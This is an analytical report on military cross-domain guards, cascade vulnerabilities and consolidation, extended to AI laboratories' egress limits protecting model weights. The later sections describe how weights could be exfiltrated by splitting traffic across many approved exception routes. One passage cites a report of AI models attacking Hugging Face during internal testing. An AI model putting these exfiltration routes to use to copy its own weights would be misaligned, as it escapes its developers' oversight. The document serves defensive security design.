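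Central management can spread some of the work, as it did when the Air Force ran its simulator guards from Orlando. A unit with only one guard needs nearly everything on the list for itself.

Many units apparently didn't keep up. Bailey of the UCDMO wrote in 2008 that experience had shown that fielded devices "are not being adequately maintained." She added that customers wanted to share information but didn't want responsibility for the equipment. She gave no failure rate, and she was arguing for shared services that her office was promoting. But neglect is plausible, because an unpatched guard passes messages as well as a patched one until somebody attacks it, so a commander might never notice that a guard was three years behind on patches.

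Biden's order to confirm patches and logs came 14 years later. The NSA probably wouldn't have needed the reports if it already had complete information about the guards, but the order doesn't prove that agencies were still neglecting them.

### What upkeep costs

No public audit or budget line appears to list the cost of maintaining one guard separately. Published contracts usually combine that cost with the cost of other equipment, or of research, as the ISSE contracts do.

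The Coast Guard's contracts give a rough idea of what a whole communications suite costs. The 2023 maintenance contract, which HigherGov lists as *70Z04423DCMPL0001*, has a ceiling of $47.8 million, of which the Coast Guard had committed $16.2 million by July 2025. Under the Navy's contract, a May 2025 order for technical support is worth up to $17.6 million over three years. HigherGov estimates in *N6523624D1014-N6523625F0323* that this order pays for about 35 full-time workers. A single update to Symphony's encryption could cost up to $1.6 million, according to HigherGov's *70Z04423DCMPL0001-70Z04426FCMPL0001*.

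Dividing these sums by the number of terminals or ships would be meaningless, since most of the money probably goes to radios, switches and other equipment. The contracts are better evidence that the Coast Guard depends on one supplier. HigherGov records a single bidder for each of the two main contracts, so the Coast Guard had no competing price to compare.

Officials seem to believe that separate guards cost more. Adam attributes the push toward central providers to lower long-term security and sustainment costs, but he gives no figures for the savings.

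### How far replacement had got by late 2026

Compliant products exist. BAE launched XTS Guard 7 for the new requirements in 2019, and X-ARBITOR joined the baseline list in 2021. Green Hills says that a small Collins Aerospace guard for a Navy combat training system has also been certified. In August 2026, Everfox announced that an updated version of its High Speed Guard had completed its latest round of baseline testing. Edwards (2026) reported in *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* that agencies could begin approving and fielding it.

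Apart from AFRL's announcement about X-ARBITOR, these are all vendors' claims about products that agencies can buy. They don't show how many old guards agencies have removed. After a new version passes its tests, each owner still has to find the money, get approval and install it. The Air Force was still paying to support ISSE in 2026, five years after its successor joined the list.

The reports that Biden ordered should contain the answer, at least up to the date of the last one, but the government hasn't published them. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), dated June 12, President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum that required the reports. The NSA still tests cross-domain products, but it now sets requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems, whose other members represent the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White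 House budget office. Those requirements may also cover alternatives to a CDS for keeping domains apart.

Trump gave the committee 90 days, until September 10, 2026, to decide which of the NSA's directives under the old memorandum to keep. The committee's decision on the upgrade reports doesn't appear to be public. Agencies must still update an inventory of their national security systems every year, but it only has to include the number of systems, so an agency could meet the requirement without revealing how many of its guards still fall short of Raise the Bar.

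## Attack surface: many guards, shared flaws and unapproved paths

An outdated guard endangers everyone on the network behind it. SIPRNet's attack surface, meaning all the points where someone could try to break in or get data out, therefore includes every connected guard, whoever runs it.

### How the risk grows with the number of guards

Suppose each guard has a probability p of failing in a given year, where failing means that an attacker gets it to pass something it should have blocked. (A guard that breaks down and passes nothing is a nuisance, but it doesn't leak.) If guards fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n guards fails is

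1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 percent, that comes to about 10 percent for 10 guards and 63 percent for 100.

The 1 percent is only illustrative. No agency appears to have published a failure rate for fielded guards, and no public source appears to document an attacker breaking through one. The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no attacker has. In DoDI 8540.01, the Department of Defense directs the NSA to run or oversee "red team" exercises, in which testers imitate an adversary's attacks on sites with working guards, but the results aren't public. A leak can also go unnoticed, because a message that fits the rules looks like ordinary traffic in the logs.

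Officials with complete records could estimate p much better than by guessing. If 1,000 guards had run for ten years without a breach, p would very probably be below 0.03 percent, and the chance of a breach somewhere among 100 guards would be at most about 3 percent a year. Outsiders can't do this calculation because breaches may not be publicly reported.

The formula also assumes that all guards are equally reliable, which is unlikely when some owners neglect theirs. Suppose 10 of the 100 guards are badly maintained and each have a 5.5 percent chance of failing, while the other 90 each have a 0.5 percent chance. The average is still 1 percent, and the chance of at least one failure barely changes, but the ten neglected guards account for more than half of the expected failures. Bringing them up to the standard of the others would cut the chance of at least one failure from 64 percent to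 39 percent, while removing ten guards at random would only cut it to about 60 percent. Finding and fixing the worst guards therefore lowers the risk much more than slightly reducing the total.

### When guards share flaws

Guards are least likely to fail independently when they are copies of one product. They run the same code, so an attacker who finds a bug in one can try it on all the others he can reach. The table compares three fleets of 100 guards, in which each guard has about a 1 percent chance of failing in a year.

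| Fleet | Chance of at least one failure | Expected failures | What a bad year looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unrelated designs | 63% | 1 | One or two guards fail |
| 100 copies, with half the risk from shared flaws and half from local mistakes | 40% | 1 | Usually one or two fail, occasionally all 100 |
| 100 copies, with all the risk from shared flaws | 1% | 1 | All 100 fail |

Standardizing on one product makes a breach less likely but potentially far larger, while the average number of failures stays the same. Which fleet is safer depends on what the guards protect. If all 100 guards connect the same two networks, one breach may give an attacker most of what he wants, so a fleet of unrelated designs is less safe because he can pick the weakest. If they protect 100 separate systems, standardizing is more dangerous because one shared flaw could expose all of them at once.

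A serious flaw is also harder to deal with when the product is common. The Department of Defense can put the product on the sunset list for immediate removal or replacement. This is easy enough with three copies in service, but with several hundred it could cut off every program that depends on the product, so officials would be under pressure to accept the flaw for a while.

Using different designs is much more useful when data has to pass through two guards in a row. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and the designs are unrelated, the chance that both fail that year is one in 10,000. If the guards are copies and all the risk comes from shared flaws, it is one in 100. But variety hurts when an attacker needs to get through only one of the guards.

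For the first situation, the Department of Defense instructs components to consider using different CDSs across a range of security levels, if suitable ones are available, such as one between unclassified and Secret networks and another between Secret and Top Secret networks. This is a good reason to have at least two designs, but it doesn't justify a different guard for each program at the same boundary. The advice is therefore compatible with a short baseline list.

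### How two approved links create an unapproved route

Two guards in a row can also create a connection that nobody approved:

```
Top Secret → [Guard 1] → Secret → [Guard 2] → Unclassified
```

Officials have approved Guard 1 to release Secret information from the Top Secret network and Guard 2 to release unclassified information from the Secret network. Each guard is strong enough for its own job. A direct link from Top Secret to unclassified would need a stronger guard, and nobody has asked for one. But an attacker who can defeat both guards effectively has that link. He can get a Top Secret file past Guard 1 as if it were Secret, move it across the Secret network, and get Guard 2 to release it as if it were unclassified.

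According to *The Cascading Problem* (Millen, 1991), computer security specialists Stephen Walker and James Anderson raised this concern at a Pentagon workshop in 1985. The NSA's National Computer Security Center published the first account of it in *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), one of the manuals known as the Rainbow Books. The center's example had two computers instead of two guards, one holding Top Secret and Secret files and the other holding Secret and Confidential files. Later researchers often call this weakness the cascade vulnerability problem.

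The owners of the two guards can't detect a cascade by checking their own connections. Guard 1's owner sees a link between Top Secret and Secret, Guard 2's owner sees a link between Secret and unclassified, and both links are within the rules. The center concluded that someone has to look at the whole network. Cascades are a particular danger with point solutions because two programs can create one even if neither program's staff knows the other program exists.

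The manual has a quick test called the nesting condition. A network passes if, for every pair of systems, the levels they handle don't overlap or one system's range contains the other's. Guard 1 handles Top Secret and Secret, while Guard 2 handles Secret and unclassified. They overlap at Secret and neither range contains the other, so the pair fails the test and needs a closer look. Networks often fail the test without having a cascade, for example when the two systems aren't connected.

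Passing the test is reassuring only if all the levels can be ranked in a single order. In Millen's example, a network with compartments, which restrict information to people cleared for a particular subject, passes the test but still has a cascade. Networks shared with different groups of allies could cause the same problem. A Secret network shared with Australia and one shared with South Korea hold different information, and neither ranks above the other.

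### Searching for a cascade

Millen's exact test is a path search that uses two sets of numbers, both on the same scale. A system's resistance measures how hard it is to defeat. The risk of a downgrade measures how much resistance a system should have before officials trust it to keep the two levels involved apart. In one of his examples, the risk is 2 from Top Secret to Secret, 1 from Secret to the next level down, and 3 from top to bottom.

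Here is the search for the two guards above, with unclassified as the bottom level:

1. Draw each network as a point and each guard as an arrow. Guard 1 has a resistance of 2 and Guard 2 has a resistance of 1, so each is exactly strong enough for its own link. Moves that the rules allow anyway, such as sending data upward, have a resistance of 0.
2. Find the easiest route between each pair of points, judging each route by its hardest step. The only route from Top Secret to unclassified has steps of 2 and 1, so its resistance is 2.
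3. Compare that with the risk of the whole descent, which is 3. Since 2 is less than 3, the network has a cascade.

On a larger network, a computer repeats step 2 for every possible stopping point k between points i and j:

P(i, j) becomes the smaller of P(i, j) and max[P(i, k), P(k, j)]

P(i, j) is the lowest resistance found so far between i and j. The algorithm checks whether a detour through k would be easier for the attacker. A computer on the network that holds several levels at once needs a separate point for each level.

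The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of points, so a network with 1,000 points takes about a billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Fitch and Hoffman developed a more general path search in *A shortest path network security model*, which covers the security of both individual systems and the whole network.

Getting a complete map is much harder than searching it. Many routes from Top Secret to unclassified would start on the intelligence networks that DISA's inventory leaves out. A search could find these routes only after someone combined the inventory with the records for those networks.

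Reviewers also can't save effort by treating a network that passed an earlier search as a single safe system. Millen describes a network of two computers. One holds Top Secret and Secret files, and the other, which is much stronger, holds files at every level from Top Secret to Confidential. This network has no cascade. Officials then connect the strong computer to a third one, which holds Secret and Confidential files. An attacker can now downgrade a Top Secret file to Secret on the first computer, send it through the strong one as ordinary Secret traffic, and downgrade it to Confidential on the third, without having to defeat the strong computer's defenses. Reviewers who treat the original network as a single strong system would miss this path.

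The shortcut is safe if every multilevel system in the block is strong enough for the block's full range of levels. Otherwise, officials have to search all the individual systems again whenever they add a link. With hundreds of separately owned guards that keep gaining flows, they would have to search continually.

### How dangerous a cascade is

Millen's search assumes that defeating two systems is no harder than defeating the tougher one. This is deliberately pessimistic, because an attacker would have to find a flaw in each system, get malicious software onto both, and make the two programs work together.

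Millen discusses a 1989 argument by a researcher named Lee that the extra difficulty of defeating two systems can be enough protection. At the time, the US government graded secure computers from D, the weakest, to A1. Lee argued that if two B2 systems have independent flaws, defeating both is about as hard as defeating one B3 system, the next grade up, or harder. On that view, many cascades wouldn't need fixing. But Lee said that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice, and Millen points out that two systems may share flaws if they have the same operating system or come from the same faulty design.

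The *Trusted Network Interpretation* has a similar exception. Network owners might disregard a cascade if attacks on the two systems were unlikely to be coordinated through "common software or common users". A military that puts the same guard at both boundaries can't use this exception, because both guards run the same software.

Guards do have one advantage over the shared computers that worried people in the 1980s. A guard may let very little through, while those computers held many kinds of files. If Guard 2 were the trucking guard, with its five short fields, it would block a Top Secret photograph even if Guard 1 had released it as Secret. The strictest guard on the route limits what can leak, but an attacker who takes control of that guard can ignore its rules.

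### Removing cascades

One fix is to make one of the two guards strong enough for the full drop from Top Secret to unclassified, since an attacker has to get through both. Another is to cut a link. If a system in the middle only relays data, its owner can encrypt the data end to end so that the system handles only ciphertext. This doesn't help when people on the middle network need to read the data, as they usually would on SIPRNet.

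Bistarelli, Foley and O'Sullivan (2005) explain in *A soft constraint-based approach to the cascade vulnerability problem* that detecting a cascade is easy, but finding the best set of links to cut to remove all cascades is NP-complete. No known method always finds the best answer to such problems and stays fast as the network grows.

Their example has five links and four cascades:

| Cascade | Links it uses |
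|---|---|
| 1 | L1 and L2 |
| 2 | L2 and L3 |
| 3 | L3 and L4 |
| 4 | L4 and L5 |

Cutting L2 and L4 breaks all four cascades. Repeatedly cutting the link that appears in the most remaining cascades is a natural shortcut, but it can take three cuts. L2, L3 and L4 each appear in two cascades, so the computer may cut L3 first. That leaves cascades 1 and 4, which share no link and so need two more cuts.

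Bistarelli and colleagues add a check that restores any link whose removal turned out to be unnecessary. If the computer cut L3, L2 and L4, the check restores L3 and leaves the best answer, with only two links cut. If it cut L3, L2 and L5, the check restores nothing, because restoring any one of them would bring back a cascade. The network is safe but has lost three links instead of two. The method is fast once the computer has a list of all the cascades, but producing that list can take too long on a large network.

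Some links matter more than others, so making the fewest cuts isn't always best. A commander would rather lose two weekly inventory reports than one missile warning. In *An optimization approach for the cascade vulnerability problem*, Servin Meneses therefore gives each link a value and looks for the set of cuts that loses the least total value. He calls cutting every offending link trivial to compute but impractical.

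When different programs own the links, someone also has to decide which program gives up its guard. That program bears the whole loss, while everyone on the network benefits. Its manager can truthfully say that the guard met every requirement and argue that the other program should give up its guard instead. I can't see two program managers settling this between themselves. The Department of Defense lets US Strategic Command order the removal of a CDS that endangers the department's networks, so somebody at least has the power to decide.

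### What the Pentagon allows

In DoDI 8540.01, the Department of Defense permits "chaining" and prohibits "cascading". Chaining means connecting a higher network to a series of lower ones, with an isolated device at each transfer that enforces all the approved rules for that transfer. Cascading means letting information flow down through more levels than a system's approval covers, without such a device.

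This use of "cascading" is narrower than the NSA's 1987 definition. The route from Top Secret through Guard 1 and Guard 2 would count as permitted chaining if each guard properly enforced its own rules. Under the 1987 definition, the same route would be a cascading problem unless one of the guards was strong enough for the full drop in classification.

The Pentagon's rule prevents the most basic mistake, a downward connection with no guard, but it doesn't set a minimum strength for the two guards together. The boards may consider the combined strength when they rate a connection's risk, and the advice to use different products suggests they might. But components are only asked to consider using different products, and a program in a hurry could easily decide to use one familiar product at both boundaries.

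### Links that nobody approved

A path search can only include the links officials know about, and the Department of Defense expects to find others. When someone discovers a CDS running without approval, or with settings that differ from the approved ones, the chain of command must be told immediately and must decide whether to disconnect it. The component must also report it as an actual or potential compromise of protected information, even if there is no sign of a leak. The number of such discoveries isn't public.

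A few unapproved links could add more risk than all the approved guards combined. A link that no laboratory has tested and no inspector visits is likely to be far riskier than an approved guard. As an invented example, suppose 100 approved guards each have a 0.5 percent chance of failing in a year. The chance of at least one failure is then 39 percent. Adding five unapproved links, each with a 20 percent chance of failing, raises it to 80 percent.

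Approved systems can also fall short of the recommended standard. The center noted in 1987 that operational needs had often led officials to approve systems weaker than its guidelines called for. It suggested restricting such systems' network connections, for example by making them one-way or having people review what crosses.

A map of cross-domain connections should also include transfers by disc. Millen suggests that if people routinely and often carry tapes between standalone computers, those transfers could need cascade analysis too. He is responding to the argument that cascades on networks can't be much of a worry because nobody analyzes tape transfers for them. His point also applies to a unit that burns a CD every morning to move files from a Secret system to an unclassified one. Those transfers may not appear in DISA's inventory of guards.

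This limits how hard officials can push consolidation. If they remove a program's guard before a shared service can carry the program's data, staff may go back to discs or set up their own link, which would raise the risk even with fewer guards in place.

### The case for and against a central guard

A central guard carries flows for many programs, so an attacker who breaks it gets more than from a guard that serves one program. This also makes it a more tempting target. A foreign intelligence service might ignore a guard that sends pickup times to a trucking company, but it could spend years attacking one that serves fifty commands.

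In an example with invented figures, a service has 1,000 flows. It could have 100 programs that each run one guard with 10 flows, or a central provider that runs 5 guards with 200 flows each. If a guard fails, all its flows are exposed, and each exposed flow costs $1 million.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance that a given guard fails | Chance of at least one failure | Loss per failure | Average loss per year |
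|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 local guards | 1% | 63% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 5 central guards, equally reliable | 1% | 5% | $200 million | $10 million |
| 5 central guards, better maintained | 0.3% | 1.5% | $200 million | $3 million |
| 5 central guards, heavily attacked | 3% | 14% | $200 million | $30 million |

If central and local guards are equally reliable, consolidating them doesn't change the average loss, which is the number of flows, times the chance that a flow's guard fails, times the damage from exposing that flow. Consolidation only replaces frequent small losses with a very large one about every twenty years. An official who expects to hold the job for three years may overvalue consolidation, because the large loss will probably come after they leave.

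The security argument for consolidation depends on central guards being harder to break than local ones, not on there being fewer of them. The best reason to expect this is faster patching. If a provider installs an urgent fix within a week and the average local owner takes three months, each flow spends about thirteen times as long behind a guard with a known flaw under local ownership. Attackers' greater interest in central guards reduces this advantage. In this example, consolidation is safer as long as the central guards' failure rate stays below 1 percent.

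That threshold depends on the assumptions. An attacker who steals 200 flows can combine them to learn things that no single flow reveals, as with the two sites that released different parts of the same ship's track. If this doubled the cost of each exposed flow, the central guards' failure rate would have to stay below 0.5 percent. However, even a small breach needs an investigation. At $5 million each, investigations would add $5 million a year to the cost of the local guards but only $250,000 to that of the equally reliable central ones.

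If central and local guards are out of service equally often, they interrupt the same number of flows on average, but a central failure stops many missions at once. Customers that have given up their own guards have no backup unless the provider keeps a spare. The Department of Defense requires providers to give at least twelve months' notice before shutting down a service, which gives customers time to move but doesn't help with a sudden failure.

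The baseline list encouraged what may be the worst arrangement, in which many programs separately run copies of the same product. One shared flaw can then expose all 1,000 flows, just as it could if a provider ran five copies of that product, and any of the 100 owners can still misconfigure a guard or fall behind on patches. Radiant Mercury, with more than 800 reported installations, is probably the closest example, although some of those copies may be centrally run.

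A few central services with two guard designs would avoid most of these problems, but a second product would need testing and upgrading. The provider would also have to decide where to put each design. Using both designs at both boundaries would limit how many flows a single flaw exposes, but some routes from Top Secret to unclassified would pass through two copies of the same guard. Using a different design at each boundary would prevent that, but one flaw could then expose every flow at a boundary. The second option seems better for networks that hold Top Secret data, and it matches the Pentagon's own example.

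## Network exceptions around AI model weights

An AI laboratory that protects its model weights also has a network boundary, and its staff, like military users, want exceptions to it. Someone who copies the weights, which are the numbers that make up a model, can run the model on other machines without the laboratory's monitoring and safeguards, and the laboratory cannot take the copy back.

### Why the size of the weights helps

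Most secrets are so small that no practical limit on traffic would stop an intruder from stealing them. An intruder on SIPRNet, for example, could send out a war plan in seconds. Model weights are unusually large files. Greenblatt (2024) argued in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a laboratory might therefore cap the total data leaving its servers at a level that lets the model answer customers but makes copying the weights impractically slow, even for an attacker who controls every server inside. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

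The cap is practical only if the model's legitimate output is small compared with its weights. Greenblatt reasoned that a laboratory's best model might generate about as many tokens (word fragments) over its lifetime as it has parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 TB. A trillion tokens at about 17 bits each, the figure Rinberg and colleagues use for uncompressed text, also take up about 2 TB. Their best lossless method shrank chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, which would reduce the model's lifetime output to roughly 200 GB.

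Real traffic could easily be much heavier. Greenblatt noted that laboratories train some cheaper models to generate far more tokens than they have parameters. He estimated about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft except by physical break-in, and about a 60 percent chance that they are a useful line of defense.

A thief also doesn't need every byte of the weights. RAND, a US research organization, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a copy with only 4 bits per weight still works decently, and that for some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. It advised laboratories to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

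### What the laboratories have published

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, which were reused in later standards. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. One option at this level lets approved researchers run any code on the weights inside an environment that limits total output to, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. At level 4, hardware enforces the limit.

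Anthropic described a control of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which it published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold weights. It called the control experimental. It expected to lower the limits over time until copying the weights unnoticed became very difficult, and said it might eventually have to move the weights to air-gapped networks. It didn't publish the limits.

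Anthropic was defending mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. It left out state operations aimed specifically at the company. It also left out "sophisticated" insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. Some of the staff most likely to hold an exception would be among these insiders.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that applications reach the weights only through a narrow interface, with defenses against exfiltration. It suggests rate limits as a possible response if attackers turn out to be able to reconstruct a model from its answers.

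By 2026 the idea had reached a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), which sets out how a laboratory might resist top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility within a larger air-gapped network. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, and anything above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft doesn't set the size of the cap. Its acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, with a note that inclusion doesn't imply endorsement.

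Anthropic has disclosed that it has exceptions to its security controls, but not how many. Its 2025 report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do, along with better measures of whether staff resolve them on time. The report refers to controls in general, so the exceptions may or may not involve outbound data. The SL5 draft gives no count either, since it sets requirements and doesn't describe any laboratory's practice. Without a count to compare with the Pentagon's 800 items, any comparison with military guards has to rest on how outbound limits work.

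### How exceptions add up

An egress exception lets one system, user or route send data out of a protected network despite the general limit on outbound data. One team might need an exception to send experiment logs to an outside analytics service, while another team might need one to back up files at a second site.

In this invented example, a laboratory has 2 TB of weights and caps each exception at 50 GB a day. Through one route, the weights would take 40 days to leave, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. Through 20 such routes, they would take 2 days. In general, copying W gigabytes through n routes, each with a daily cap of c gigabytes, takes

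W ÷ (n × c) days

The last column of the table applies RAND's advice to assume that a useful copy is ten times smaller.

| Open routes | Most that can leave per day | Time for 2 TB | Time for a 200 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 GB | 40 days | 4 days |
| 5 | 250 GB | 8 days | 19 hours |
| 20 | 1,000 GB | 2 days | 5 hours |
| 20, with a total cap of 50 GB a day | 50 GB | 40 days | 4 days |

Unlike a leak through a military guard, this theft doesn't require any control to fail. All 20 limits work as intended, and each route's owner sees an approved amount of traffic. A patient attacker could send 5 GB a day through each route, a tenth of the cap, and still finish in 20 days. Only a limit or an alarm on the total traffic across all routes would catch the theft.

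The attacker still has to reach all the routes. If each exception belongs to a different machine with its own login, that means breaking into 20 machines. If the exceptions belong to user accounts on one shared cluster, a single break-in may be enough. Legitimate traffic also takes up part of each cap, leaving less for the attacker. The attacker could also be an AI model. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, report that OpenAI's own models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing.

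Even careful proposals can run into this problem. As an example for level 3, RAND suggests limiting each approved researcher to 1 GB of output a month and setting a hard cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. One researcher would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model at that rate, but 50 accounts could send out 600 GB a year. That is 60 times another of RAND's example limits, a total of 1 percent of the model's size. If the model used 16 bits per weight, a 4-bit copy would be 250 GB, and the 50 accounts could send it out in five months. A laboratory that adopted both limits would have to let the 1 percent total override the individual quotas.

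A daily cap also only delays a large transfer. At 50 GB a day, even a single route can carry 18 TB a year. The 1 percent rule would allow the laboratory in the example 20 GB a year, about 1/900 as much. That rule is for researchers who run their own code on the weights, so the model's answers to customers would need a separate and much larger allowance.

### Where the military comparison holds

Little is public about the laboratories' exceptions, so most of the parallels are inferred from how large technical organizations work. The clearest parallel is local need. A team that wants to send data out gets all the benefit of an exception, while everyone who depends on the weights shares the risk. A request for 50 GB a day looks harmless on its own, and a manager who can approve his own team's request has little reason to ask about the other 19 routes.

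Officials started cutting the 2006 list without a complete register of working guards, and Anthropic may have had a milder version of this problem. *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement that accompanied its report, called the bandwidth controls "a forcing function to understand and govern" how data leaves the company's internal systems. If Anthropic learned about its outbound flows by trying to limit them, it probably didn't fully understand them beforehand.

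Exceptions go out of date, as guards' rule sets do. A team may finish its project and leave the route open, or start storing weights on a machine that had only test data when someone approved its exception. Outdated exceptions at a laboratory may be harder to notice than outdated guard rules, because people complain when a guard's rules are too narrow and it blocks their messages, while an exception that is too wide causes no trouble until somebody abuses it.

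Officers also rotate to other posts, and engineers change teams or employers. Once the person who asked for a route has gone, a successor will hesitate to delete it because something important might still depend on it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Guards are expensive to buy and slow to approve, whereas an egress exception may be one line in a firewall's configuration. An AI lab therefore avoids most of what the military spends on laboratory tests, spare parts and hardware upgrades, and could tighten every exception in an afternoon. But exceptions can also multiply more easily, since an engineer with the right permissions could add 20 in a morning.

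Authority is also simpler at a laboratory. A Navy command can't switch off an Air Force guard, but a laboratory's security chief can usually close any route on the company's own network. That authority may not cover every copy of the weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls. Its report gives audit logging and access approval as examples but not egress limits, though the list may be incomplete. *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI by a co-writer of the SL5 draft, mentions that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

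A rate limit at the main data center does not protect those copies. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) makes the general point that a rate limit works only if it covers every output connection at every site that stores the weights.

The most important difference is that a guard filters data by its content, while an egress limit restricts its volume. Conflicts between two guards' rule sets are hard to find, but a computer can total volumes every minute without anyone reading the data. The laboratory's problem is therefore much easier, as long as the secret is large.

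Many of a laboratory's secrets are small. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve models. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. RAND adds that a laboratory can't gather them on a few secure servers, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. No practical limit on data volume could protect these secrets or the password to an important system.

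To protect small secrets on its network, a laboratory has to inspect what leaves, so it faces some of the military's problems with rule sets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends content quotas and enforced formats as well as rate limits. Thiergart and colleagues base their draft on the federal security catalog, which describes preventing exfiltration as "closely associated with cross-domain solutions" and guards.

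### Controls for a laboratory

A cap on total outbound data should come first, because it is the one control that still works when the others fail. If all outbound traffic must pass through one point with a fixed limit, neither a forgotten exception nor one an attacker adds can let out more data than the limit allows. Hardware should enforce the cap, as RAND proposes for level 4 and the SL5 draft proposes for its enclaves. Otherwise, someone who can edit the exceptions might also be able to raise the cap.

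Responses to customers need a separate cap, or heavy customer traffic would cut off the researchers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests letting a response out only if it matches an incoming request. A program inside the data center then can't start a transfer by itself, and an attacker has to send requests from outside, where the laboratory can check who sent them.

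To divide up the capacity, the laboratory needs a single register that gives each exception's sender, destination, daily cap, purpose, owner and expiry date. The Pentagon's guards can run without being listed in DISA's inventory, because the inventory doesn't control them. The laboratory can avoid this problem by generating its firewall rules directly from the register, so that a route missing from the register won't work.

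Each exception also needs a named person who can explain why it exists. When that person leaves or changes teams, the exception should close unless someone else accepts it. Anthropic already assigns critical parts of its code to designated teams. A team outlasts any one employee's tenure, so it makes a good backup owner, but it is easier to ignore than a named person.

Expiry dates work better for exceptions than for guards, because removing a guard can interrupt a mission. A laboratory can delete exceptions automatically unless someone renews them, much as Anthropic lets employees' permission to access weights time out. Suppose a laboratory opens four exceptions a month, each with a cap of 50 GB a day. If nobody closes any, it will have 96 after two years, and together they could move 2 TB out of the network in 10 hours. If each one expires after three months without renewal, no more than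 12 will be open at once, and the same transfer will take more than three days. That is still too fast, so the laboratory needs the total cap as well as expiry dates.

Most requests probably resemble earlier ones, so a laboratory can approve standard templates in advance. It should also limit the number of copies, as the Pentagon does with repeatable authorizations for identical guards. The maximum number makes the worst case easy to calculate, as in this invented set for a laboratory with a total cap of 50 GB a day:

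| Template | Daily cap per route | Maximum number | Most that can leave per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment logs to an approved vendor | 1 GB | 20 | 20 GB |
| Code to an outside repository | 0.5 GB | 10 | 5 GB |
| Files to a research partner | 5 GB | 3 | 15 GB |
| All | | 33 | 40 GB |

The remaining 10 GB is available for unusual requests. The laboratory could approve routes whose combined allowances exceed the cap, since few teams use their full allowance every day. The cap would still apply, so some transfers would have to wait on busy days.

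Finally, someone has to review the routes in combination. Adding up their caps gives the total that can leave per day when every route leads straight from the weights to the outside, but real networks have stages. Suppose three routes of 50 GB a day lead from the weight servers to a research network, and 20 more such routes lead from there to the internet. The first stage limits the outflow to 150 GB a day, so 2 TB of weights would take about 13 days to leave. If staff later open 17 more routes at the first stage, the time falls to 2 days.

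The people who approve those 17 routes may see only transfers between two internal networks, while those who approved the internet routes saw a network that held no weights. As with two guards in a row, neither group can see the danger by looking only at its own links. Standard software can quickly calculate the maximum flow, which is the most that can get through the network, so a laboratory could run the calculation every time someone adds an exception.

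### The cost to research

Researchers can reasonably object that a central gate will slow them down. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, need full access to the weights and don't fit any of the interfaces it recommends. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves, so researchers there couldn't write and test code as they go. These restrictions would hinder some safety research.

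RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes one of the strictest designs, a facility with one-way data diodes. It recommends such facilities only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connectivity and fixed software make them impractical for general use. In a separate report on how the government could strengthen laboratories' security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

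A slow approval process can also make security worse. Like the military staff who burned CDs, a researcher who has waited three weeks for an exception may get around the controls by copying the files to a laptop.

Central approval doesn't have to be slow. Software can approve a request within minutes if it fits a template, and two people could approve an urgent one for 24 hours. Unlike the Pentagon's interim approvals, this urgent approval would expire automatically, and the total cap would still apply. Only unusual requests would have to wait for a full review.

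Much research data also never needs to leave. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' servers next to the data center, so that large files move over a local network and only results go outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose that laboratories process outputs inside the enclave and send out only what people need, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. They also propose letting AI models run experiments outside the enclaves, on confined machines in the wider protected network, where code doesn't need full human review before it runs.

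Compression could free up more capacity. Rinberg and colleagues had a small model, Claude Haiku, send a larger one, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits per problem had to leave Opus's servers. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7 to 72 percent of Haiku's mistakes on problems Opus could solve. But part of the gain came from Haiku's extra reasoning. On one set of school math problems, Haiku corrected 23 percent of these mistakes with Opus's answers and 19 percent when it answered the questions itself. Ordinary text compression looks more useful for now, though it fails if the computers at each end calculate even slightly different probabilities. An attacker can use the same techniques to convey more information with each bit.

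The reply is weakest for training runs that span several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their cap may make such training infeasible, but they speculate that some kinds could work if staff carried the updates between sites on physical media once a day. Their cap also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, which may not be true of a small model with many users. In either case, a laboratory that raises the cap has to rely more on detecting a theft in progress.
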